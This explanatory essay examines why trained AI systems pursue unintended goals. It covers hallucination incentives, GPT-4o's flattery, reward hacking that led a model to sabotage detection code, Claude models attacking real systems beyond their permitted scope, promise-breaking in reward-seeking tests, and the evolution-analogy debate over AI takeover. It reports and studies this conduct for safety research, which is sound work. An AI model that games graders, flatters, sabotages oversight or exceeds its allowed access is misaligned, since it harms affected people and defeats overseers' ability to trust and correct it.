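In a maze experiment, the researchers know which feature to vary because they chose it. Shah and colleagues argue that outside such experiments, the hard part is anticipating what will change. They imagine an assistant trained before the Covid pandemic to arrange Alice's social life. She always met her friends in restaurants, so it learned to book restaurants, and it keeps booking them during the pandemic, when she would rather talk by video. Its developers could have varied the restaurants, friends and times in training and still not included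 a pandemic.

Developers can also look for a wrong goal directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent that learned to cross a grid to a goal that was always in the same corner. Its policy was a decision tree, a set of simple rules a person can read, and the rules showed that the agent had not learned to look for the goal. A large neural network is much harder to read.

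Another option is for the system to keep every goal that fits its training and ask a person when those goals lead to different choices. Given two direct flights, the booking assistant would find that one set of weights ranks the cheaper flight higher and another ranks the more expensive one higher, so it would ask Alice. But a great many other sets of weights also fit her two past choices, and if the assistant asked whenever any of them ranked the flights differently, Alice would have to choose most of her flights herself.

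## Strategies that language models carry from training into use

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Developers then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores its answers. The grader may be a person, another model trained to imitate people's ratings, or a program that tests the model's code. By this stage the model knows a lot about people and how they test each other, so it can learn strategies that an agent in a maze could not, including strategies aimed at the grader.

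Researchers produced most of the maze failures on purpose, but several of the failures below appeared in models that companies had released or were preparing to release. These are better evidence that the problem occurs in practice, though their causes are harder to find because nobody had set up the training as an experiment.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

In May 2025, researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep producing such plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations, because the usual tests reward guessing.

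Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best guess is right with probability p, guessing earns p points on average and admitting ignorance earns none. Even a random guess at a birthday averages 1/365 of a point. Kalai and his co-authors examined ten widely used benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare models, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give it partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing falsehoods.

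Users may ask a model the same questions it saw in testing, but mistakes do more harm in use. A confident wrong answer can be worse than no answer, because the user may act on it instead of looking elsewhere. The problem is mainly reward misspecification, since the test's score rewards guessing.

The score does not explain how the falsehoods first arise. Kalai and colleagues show that a model would produce some even if the documents it learned from in the first stage of training contained no errors. No pattern links people to their birthdays, so a model can only learn them one by one. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but a score that rewards guessing discourages this.

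A benchmark measures a finished model without changing it, but it affects training indirectly because developers want high scores and choose their training methods accordingly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a more direct route. Human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and a reward model trained to imitate their ratings then rewards the language model for confident, fluent answers.

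Some hallucination may be unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can be correct on every possible input. But a model that lacks an answer can still decline to give one. The same paper cites evidence that larger models are reasonably good at estimating how likely their answers are to be right, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

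Kalai and his co-authors propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" still scores 0. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | t = 0.75 (penalty of 3) | t = 0.9 (penalty of 9) |
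|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The paper recommends that the main benchmarks adopt this rule, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence alongside many tests that reward guessing. The proposal corrects the incentive, but the paper does not measure how much it would reduce hallucination.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

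In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of the cause. The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the new reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

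A hypothetical example shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If approval makes up 20% of the reward, the frank answer earns the higher reward, 7.4 to 6.6. At 40%, the flattering answer does, 7.2 to 6.8, even though each answer's scores on the two signals are unchanged.

For flattery, conditions in use were closer to those in training than they were for guessing. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its other automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the release checks tested for flattery, and the company released the update because users had responded well. User approval was part of both the training reward and the evidence for release, so that evidence shared a weakness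 with the reward it was meant to test.

The fault was again in the score. OpenAI mentions risks of emotional over-reliance and harm to mental health, but does not report how many people the update harmed. It now plans to test for flattery before a release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics look good.

### Cheating on coding tests

Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a working program may find that it can make the program exit with a "success" signal before any tests run. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) studied what else a model learns when reward hacking works.

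Researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had used in real training runs. They chose tasks they knew were open to cheating, and the model learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users in test scenarios, and when asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. Further safety training with ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

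The model cheated because the tests passed programs that did not work. This flaw does not explain the sabotage, which earned no reward in training, so the model had learned something broader than a few tricks for passing tests.

The model's other misbehaviour depended heavily on what it had been asked to do in training. In a method called inoculation prompting, the researchers added a line to the training instructions saying that reward hacking was acceptable. A model trained with this line behaved almost the same in training as one trained without it, cheating on more than 99% of tasks and earning similar rewards, but its other misbehaviour was 75–90% lower. A plausible explanation is that cheating against instructions teaches a model to ignore what people want, while cheating with permission doesn't, because the model is still doing as it was told.

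Inoculation prompting limits how far the damage spreads, but it does not make the model write working code, so developers still have to repair the tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a partial remedy and cites later work in which models trained this way still generalised badly. The original experiment also made cheating unusually easy, since the researchers taught the model tricks in advance and selected tasks where the tricks would work.

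### Claude models in cybersecurity exercises

The closest parallel to sugar in production-grade models comes from Anthropic's own security testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. In each test, the model's task was to attack a fictional company and find a piece of secret information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

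In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, then copied and altered the company's user records.

Anthropic first described three of the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It considered them closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models seemed to believe that the internet they had reached was part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that it had relied too heavily on the models' written reasoning. It now identified "biased reasoning", meaning that the models read evidence in ways that justified carrying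 on, and "recklessness", a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

Anthropic tested this diagnosis on Mythos 5 by showing fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence after only about 1% of its actions. It could therefore read the evidence correctly, but it rarely did so while pursuing the task.

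The researchers then replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model said it was or might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, with or without those signs. An unambiguous statement that it had reached a live system on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it. The model's belief that it was in a simulation therefore explains only some of its behavior.

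One habit learned in training that could explain this is assuming that everything is simulated. Many of the environments in which Claude models train really are simulations, so the assumption was usually correct, and a model would lose nothing by never checking it. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model used the assumption to excuse reckless or dishonest behaviour. For example, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card on the grounds that the website was only a mock-up. Many of these episodes came from faulty tasks that had no proper solution.

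Anthropic found that this excuse became rarer as training went on, which is evidence against training having rewarded it. This does not rule out the explanation, because a habit can survive without being rewarded if it doesn't lower the reward. But the habit explains only some of the incidents. Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, apparently because it assumed that the exercise covered anything it could reach. Making the company look more real did not change the model's behavior. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which it engaged with the company from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was only reading.

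A habit of persisting fits more of the evidence. Most training tasks can be solved, and a model that gives up usually gets no reward, so training is likely to favour persistence. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped at once in 90% of replays. When it had taken three more turns since the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. But persistence does not explain everything either. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abandon it. A fault in the test prevented it from quitting, and it tried to give up seven more times.

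Anthropic has some evidence that training can weaken the tendency to carry on. It had built tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarded a model only for accepting failure. It left these out of the final training of Mythos 5 because it suspected they made the model lazy, and its employees found the version without them easier to use. Later it took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it further with a wider set of these tasks. On a 1-to-10 scale where higher scores mean more severely biased reasoning, the midway copy averaged 5.2, the finished Mythos 5 4.1, and the version trained on the wider set 2.8.

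Anthropic now thinks that leaving the tasks out was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour. The released version was also trained with a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions. This may have contributed too, because a model that has learned not to ask questions may be less likely to ask whether it has permission.

Reward hacking is another possible cause. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged cheating, then tested it in a simplified simulation of an attack that OpenAI's models had carried out on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This version attacked in 38% of runs. None of Anthropic's released models attacked, but neither did Mythos 5, so the test shows that training on cheating can lead to such attacks, but not that it caused the incident with Mythos 5.

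Anthropic found no single root cause, and the evidence does not place the fault wholly in either the score or what the models learned from it. Some training tasks were faulty, but most of the evidence points to strategies that had worked in training and that the models then applied too widely. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the program running the simulation was meant to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also did harm only after saying, correctly in this case, that they were in a simulation.

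### Particular habits or the pursuit of reward

A model could learn to guess, flatter and persist as separate habits, without any idea of how it is graded. It could instead learn one general strategy, working out what the grader rewards and doing that, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. This is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that does what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards what they intend.

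The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore changed what models believed about the grader by training them on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In these documents, the grader favoured one thing and another authority (OpenAI's leadership, the users or European law) favoured the opposite. Telling a model in its instructions what the grader rewards would not work well, because a capable model may recognise the test and give the answer it thinks the testers want.

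Including a second authority was important because, in early trials, a model that learned one authority's preference often assumed that the others shared it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership would want it to obey the law, and adopted the style. If the grader and the users want opposite things in the documents, the model can't please both.

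Most of the tests used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. For each choice, the researchers made two copies of a model and reversed the two authorities' preferences in one of them. If R is the share of programs that use double quotation marks, the measure is

gap = logit R(grader wants double, users want single) − logit R(grader wants single, users want double)

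where logit R = ln(R/(1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The logit makes changes comparable whether a style was rare or common to begin with.

The researchers first tested the method on three models they had trained to please a known authority. It correctly identified the models that favoured the grader and the leadership. The model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks, which they attributed mostly to weak training. The method therefore gives good evidence that a model has changed, but is less reliable as an absolute measure of whom the model serves.

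The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run that was meant to improve the abilities of OpenAI's o3 and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly than the earliest one. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less, although they should have grown too if the later checkpoints had merely absorbed the documents better. The trend was clear on some sets of tasks but mixed on others.

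The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
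|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. But it became much more honest when it believed that the grader wanted honesty. A developer who saw only the 9% might conclude that the model valued keeping promises. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

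Training models to cheat had an even clearer effect. The average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style was 33 percentage points in the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, and 86 in a version that other researchers had trained to reward hack. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. These results support the idea that learning to exploit graders also makes a model give more weight to graders' preferences, but the size of the effect varies a lot between models.

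Reward-seeking does not always appear. LessWrong user vigji (2026) reports in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the effect did not replicate in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from before and after its reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 probably had much less of this training than o3, so reward-seeking may need more training to emerge, but two models are too few to establish that.

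Højmark and colleagues also leave open whether a reward-seeking model seeks reward for its own sake or seeks approval only as a means, for example to avoid further training that would change its goals. Both kinds of model would behave the same way while a grader is present. Without a grader, a model that seeks approval only as a means has no reason to keep seeking it, and it is unclear what a model that values approval as an end would do.

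### What this means for varied training

Varied training worked in CoinRun because an agent that ran to the end of the level lost reward when the coin was elsewhere. Varied training does not penalize reward-seeking in this way, because a model that correctly works out what the grader rewards will score well on every task, however much developers vary them.

More variety could even make the problem worse. *Physics of RL*, an essay about a simplified mathematical model, hypothesizes that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when reinforcement learning is more diverse. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test such arguments with numbers.

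As an invented example, suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts during training, spread evenly over several kinds of task. For each kind, the model has a trick that works only there, and it uses that trick in 10% of its attempts at that kind of task. In 0.1% of all its attempts, it works out what the grader wants. Both strategies always earn full reward.

| Kinds of task | Rewards for each trick | Rewards for working out what the grader wants |
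|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 |

When training includes more kinds of task, the model gets less practice at each trick but just as much at working out what the grader rewards. If the model began by thinking about the grader only a tenth as often, that strategy would need 1,000 kinds of task instead of 100 to catch up with the tricks. *Physics of RL* describes the same kind of trade-off, in which enough variety in the tasks can make up for reward-seeking being rare at the start.

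But doing what people intend also works across many tasks, so variety should favour both it and reward-seeking over narrow tricks, without deciding between the two. Faulty graders favour reward-seeking, because both strategies earn the same reward when the grader is accurate, but only a reward-seeker takes advantage of a grader that can be fooled. Training on a thousand varied tasks with sound grading may therefore be safer than training on a hundred that include several broken tests.

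Varied training is still a good remedy for particular habits. A model that always persists will lose reward on tasks where it should stop, and Anthropic's impossible tasks reduced biased reasoning. This result does not show whether the model learned to respect limits or learned that graders sometimes reward stopping. Developers could test this with the method that Højmark and colleagues used. They would give documents in which graders reward persistence at any cost to one copy of the model, then check whether that copy still stops.

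## Whether evolution is a fair guide to trained AI systems

Yudkowsky and Soares use human appetites to argue that nobody yet knows how to safely train a superintelligence, an AI system far more intelligent than people. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they predict that one built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Many of their critics accept that the taste for sugar no longer serves its old purpose, but dispute whether this is evidence about AI.

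### From appetites to AI

The argument begins with how developers make AI systems. They train a network by gradient descent and may not understand the result, whereas an engineer designs a car part by part and knows what each part does. *IABIED Book Review*, which summarises the arguments on both sides, quotes the book's description of AI systems as "grown, not crafted".

Natural selection also grew minds, and the book tells a story about two aliens who try to predict what early humans' descendants will want. One expects them to care only about spreading their genes, so they will eat only nourishing food and have sex only to have children. The other expects them to have various drives that used to go along with reproduction, and to keep following those drives even after learning what they were for. The second alien is right, since people eat artificial sweeteners and use contraception. According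 to *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, gradient descent also tends to build in unintended drives, because it reinforces whatever most easily improves behaviour straight away.

The next premise is that new abilities widen the gap between a drive and its original purpose. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that what people liked to eat became very different from what was good for them only once they could make foods such as Oreos. An AI system that becomes more capable also gains options it never had in training, and some may satisfy its drives better than helping people does.

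Yudkowsky and Soares also think the details are nearly impossible to foresee. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases their view as saying that you can predict little about what a mind will want in other circumstances from how it was selected or trained. For instance, someone who knew only how human taste evolved would probably not have guessed that people would enjoy ice cream.

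The remaining premises do not come from human appetites. An AI that can modify itself will do so according to its existing preferences, and *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, a page in the book's online supplement, treats self-modification as another point where the AI's goals could diverge from human ones. Human values are a tiny part of the range of possible goals, so an AI is unlikely to arrive at them by accident. A superintelligence with other goals would use the world's matter and energy for its own ends, and people would die as a side effect. Another page, *Human Values Are Contingent*, accepts that the problem would be easier to solve with many decades of work and unlimited retries, but says researchers do not have unlimited retries.

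The book concludes that an advanced AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". On the Effective Altruism Forum, *review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* objects that the book barely justifies this step. Human evolution is only one example of a training process. It can show that a process of this general kind produced unintended preferences, but different training might have produced better ones.

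### Ice cream and two levels of learning

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison altogether. The "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in an AI's abilities after which it no longer behaves well. Pope argues that humans' own leap in abilities and their failure to pursue genetic fitness both came from an arrangement that AI developers do not use.

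Genes set up the brain's reward circuits, and each person then learns from those circuits over a lifetime. When someone tries ice cream, the circuits deliver a reward, and the person becomes more likely to eat it again, as expected from ordinary reinforcement learning. This person was not trained on an ancestral diet and then moved to a modern one. Pope describes ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs on different data, so it is no surprise that they behave differently.

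If this is right, an AI failure would match the ice-cream case only if developers rewarded the unwanted behaviour during training. They could see it happening and change the reward, which evolution cannot do within a person's lifetime.

The two levels also differ in how much learning they do. If a brain makes two updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person makes about 1.2 billion updates for every step evolution takes. Pope writes that to repeat evolution's mistake, developers would have to build an inner learner whose training signal left out human values, give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He compares evolution to a car company that fits landmines as hubcaps. Its cars sometimes explode, but other manufacturers learn almost nothing from this about building safe cars.

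One reply is that the pleasure of sweetness is inborn, even though people learn to like ice cream. The circuits that produce this pleasure evolved with one range of foods and now respond to another, so their conditions did change, although not within the individual person's lifetime. Within that lifetime, sugar looks more like reward misspecification than goal misgeneralisation, because the brain rewards the wrong foods throughout. Developers can also misspecify a reward they choose themselves, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-4o on users' approval and got a model that flattered people.

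Another reply is that AI systems may also have two levels. A language model goes through a long period of training, then picks up new information in each conversation without any change to its weights. Training would correspond to evolutionary history and the conversation to a lifetime. The parallel is loose, because a conversation usually contains much less new experience than a life, and developers can test thousands of conversations before they release a model.

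Experiments on AI provide a better answer to Pope than biology does. The key-collecting agent learned on one level, from a correct reward, and still pursued the wrong thing when the researchers tested it in new mazes. Pope argues that human evolution lacks this sequence of training and deployment. Pope is right that sugar is a poor model of that sequence, but proxies can fail without evolution's two levels.

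### What natural selection selects

Another objection is that natural selection has no goal at all. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the dispute, lists Kaj Sotala's 2023 essay "Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target" among the main contributions to the debate.

In Sotala's example, a breeder who wants pale moths has 100 moths, each with two copies of a colour gene. Of these, 36 have two pale copies, 48 have one pale and one dark, and 16 have two dark copies. The breeder lets all of the first group, three quarters of the second and half of the third breed, and each breeding moth passes on 100 copies.

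| Version of the gene | Copies before | Copies after | Fitness (copies after ÷ copies before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pale | 120 | 5,400 | 45 |
| Dark | 80 | 2,600 | 32.5 |

The breeder was selecting for paleness. The fitness figures only measure how strongly the breeder's choices favoured one version over the other, and the arithmetic would be the same if birds did the choosing. Selection can also reverse. When soot darkened English cities, dark peppered moths became common because birds found them harder to see, and pale ones recovered after the air became cleaner.

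On this view, selection favoured people who liked sweet food, wanted sex and cared for their children, and most people still do all of these things. Sotala argues that contraception is a poor example of a drive that no longer serves reproduction. Wanting sex was never enough to produce surviving descendants, because a baby dies unless someone wants to look after it. Some forager societies have limited their families through infanticide or neglect, so people weighed children against other aims long before modern contraception. In one 2022 survey, only 22% of people neither had children nor wanted them. Sotala thinks that if developers consistently train an AI to care about human values, its alignment might hold up better than human drives have, because selection gave people many competing drives.

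Critics replied that infanticide is a very poor substitute for contraception, since the mother still bears the danger and physical burden of pregnancy. Contraception therefore did make it easier for people to satisfy their sex drive without pregnancy.

Sotala's account also doesn't remove the main worry, because the analogy only requires that a drive can stay the same while its effects change. People's liking for sweetness has lasted very well, but what it leads them to eat has changed. Developers usually care about the effects of an AI's behaviour, so they would take little comfort in a system still doing what they had rewarded if its effects had changed. Sotala accepts this weaker argument but objects to a stronger one, which treats human history as evidence that AI systems will go catastrophically wrong by default.

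The remaining disagreement is about how much behaviour can change while drives stay the same. A drive such as blinking more or less fixes what the body does, but curiosity or fear of death leaves people to work out what to do, so their actions can change completely when they learn something new. For most of history nobody could try to eradicate a disease, but people later eradicated smallpox without needing a new drive. Sotala answers that ancient people would have understood the motive and might have celebrated the doctors. That is reassuring if an AI starts with drives that people share, but an AI with slightly different drives would have the same freedom to find new means, and could come to act in ways its developers would not recognise.

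### Eight billion people

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (Cannell, 2023) reaches the opposite conclusion from the same history. As *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* summarises the argument, evolution favours things that make many copies of themselves, and humans have been enormously successful at this. Another episode of Clearer Thinking puts the human population at fewer than 5 million ten thousand years ago, 1 billion in 1800 and more than 8 billion now.

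The episode attributes the recent growth to people becoming better at keeping their children alive. This is an important counterexample to the sugar story. Parental love is also a drive that selection favoured for its results, and modern medicine gave parents new ways to act on it. These brought the drive and its original goal closer together, because more children survived to have children of their own.

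Population size, however, is an imperfect measure of success. Natural selection changes how common genes are relative to their alternatives within a population, and a species can grow without any such change. The growth may also be temporary. *A lot of people want kids*, another page in the book's supplement, reports that births per woman in the most industrialised regions fell from roughly three or four in 1950 to two or fewer in 2023. According to the podcast episode, the population could eventually shrink as steeply as it grew.

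Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on what people do not do. If people wanted to spread their genes as widely as possible, they would compete to donate to sperm and egg banks, but the banks have to pay donors. Dynomight's *Indirect lessons from human alignment* mentions a Dutch man who donated sperm so often that he may have 1,000 biological children, 500 times as many as a father of two.

Whether this counts as failure depends on the standard. Nearly all men have far fewer descendants than they could, but humans are doing very well compared with dying out. Marklund and his co-authors argued that an AI agent can fall far short of the best possible outcome and still be useful. By the same reasoning, the unused sperm banks are not evidence of disaster, but they do show that an intelligent agent can know exactly how to serve the goal it was selected for and have no interest in doing so.

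Dynomight tries to reconcile the two sides by asking separately whether people still pursue the simpler aims that used to lead to reproduction, and whether those aims still lead there. The essay scores modern people from 0 to 10 on seven aims, with 10 for pursuing an aim as strongly as their ancestors did. Status gets 10, immediate physical needs 9.5, safety 9, finding a mate and keeping one 8 each, parenting 7 and friendship 6, for an average of about 8.2. The numbers are openly made up, but they illustrate the essay's point that most of the drives are still strong.

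The aims now lead to reproduction much less reliably, since none of them gives people a reason to donate sperm. Dynomight also credits culture with some of the births that still occur, because parents raise children to want families, and sees no obvious equivalent that would keep an AI working toward its intended goal. By analogy, training could instil a drive in an AI very reliably and still fail if the drive developers chose stops producing the results they want.

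Most people do care about having children, so an AI might likewise care about people to some extent. *A lot of people want kids* tests this hope by imagining a treatment that replaces all of a child's DNA with other molecular machinery. The child keeps the same personality but becomes immune to every illness. It predicts that most parents would eventually accept the treatment, although their children would no longer carry their genes. Similarly, it argues, an AI that cared about something like friendliness might satisfy that care in a way no human would want. The example shows how a drive could separate even further from its goal, but it depends on a guess about what parents would choose and doesn't estimate how likely an AI is to do the equivalent.

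### Watching and retraining

Evolution shaped people without foresight of modern conditions or any test of how they would behave in them. AI developers can test a system in many environments, including ones designed to provoke failure. They can change the system's training data and rewards, train it against seeking power, and, to a limited extent, examine parts of the network directly. They can also keep training new versions after conditions change.

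Pope expected methods for improving behaviour to keep working as AI systems became more capable. He listed eight such methods and eleven recent advances in capabilities, and predicted that no pairing of a method with an advance would cause catastrophic interference. He had not tested this prediction, and he urged researchers to do so by choosing pairs at random and measuring the interference. He also warned that an AI which repeatedly refined its own training data could drift away from human values.

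Some critics therefore prefer a comparison with animal breeding. If people bred an animal for friendliness over many generations and kept checking the results, they would probably get a friendly animal, at least in familiar conditions. Defenders of the evolution analogy reply that breeders control only the traits they select for. People bred pugs for their looks and got dogs with breathing problems. A tiger's orange coat hides it from prey that cannot tell orange from green, so the prey's failure to notice the tiger is no evidence that a human would miss it. Similarly, testing an AI shapes only the traits that the tests can detect.

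This reply makes the untested features sound arbitrary, but a network's bias towards simple solutions makes some of them more likely than others. The simple solution is not always the one developers want, as CoinRun showed. Developers therefore have to know which situations to include in training, and they cannot learn that from the breeding analogy.

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss how evolution differs from gradient descent. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases, or roughly 750 megabytes, and natural selection can add only a few bits of information to it per generation. Gradient descent calculates an adjustment for each of a network's billions of settings for every batch of text. This might seem to give developers much finer control.

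The two authors draw the opposite lesson. They argue that selection had to use shortcuts because genes can hold so little information, and real friendliness was a compact way to make someone look like a good friend. A network can store a vast number of patterns of friendly conversation, so it may not need to be friendly. People can also understand others' pain partly by using their own similar brains, while an AI has to learn about humans from the outside. This is a plausible but speculative account of why human kindness might not reappear in AI.

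If evolution and AI training are different enough that human kindness is no guide to AI, critics can fairly ask why human appetites are a better one. The authors' best defence is that their argument needs only a narrow similarity, which is that both processes adjust hidden machinery according to its outward results. They recommend using specific, narrow analogies with care and warn against broader biological ones. The similarity explains how an unintended drive can arise, but the differences may affect how often that happens and which drives appear.

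Retraining helps only if developers notice the problem in time. One participant in the discussion of *sharp left turn discourse* argues that developers learn from each generation of models and can use that experience to fill gaps in the next generation's training without taking dangerously large steps. The participant admits that this argument could fail if AI systems began to improve themselves, especially without a human involved. A sceptic answers that the lack of a sudden failure so far is weak evidence that one will never happen.

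OpenAI missed GPT-4o's flattery before release, but it could correct the mistake by withdrawing the update because the flattery was visible and the company still controlled the model. Correction has limits, though, and some situations are much harder to try out beforehand, such as one in which an AI could successfully overrule everyone. Giving an AI a little power does not reproduce that situation, and a capable system may recognise a staged version as a test.

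### What the sugar case supports

An analogy deserves more trust if it makes correct predictions about matters other than the one in dispute. A reply in *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* offers several. For example, evolutionary arms races are common, and people who try to fool AI systems can usually outpace those who defend them. The reply also compares evolution's invention of brains with training's production of networks that learn from the text in front of them, but calls this comparison more tenuous. These parallels give the analogy some support, but they mostly match facts researchers already knew, and they do not show that the analogy can predict an AI's goals.

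The sugar case supports the claim that proxies *can* fail when conditions change. One good example is enough to support this claim, as long as the goal is clear. Sugar is a good example if the goal is health, and contraception is a good example if the goal is reproduction. The maze experiments demonstrate the same kind of failure in trained agents, so the claim no longer depends on evolution when applied to AI.

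To show that proxies *usually* fail, researchers would have to take a large set of drives, chosen without regard to how they turned out, and count how many stopped serving their goal. People cite sugar because it went wrong, and they seldom mention the fear of heights or thirst, which still makes people drink when they need water. Dynomight's list is a small step towards such a count, but its scores are guesses and it covers only one species. A count for humans would not transfer directly to AI, since the training and the size of the later change would be different.

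The sugar case gives almost no support to the claim that the failure would be *catastrophic*. Sugar has made many people ill, but the population kept growing, and people found partial remedies. The prediction of extinction rests on other premises: that a superintelligence would be very powerful, would care little about people and would leave them few chances to correct it. Transformer's *Book Review* objects that the book does not convincingly explain why humans keep monkeys around when eliminating them might better suit human aims. Humans have also unintentionally driven many other species extinct, so their record does not settle how a more powerful species or machine would treat a weaker one.

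In one respect, the sugar example may make the AI problem look easier than it is. People who eat too much sugar have a reason to change because they are harming themselves, but an AI whose drives harmed people might have no such reason. *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* argues that an AI that does not care about human welfare probably does not care about becoming one that does. People would then have to correct the AI themselves, while they could still retrain it or switch it off.
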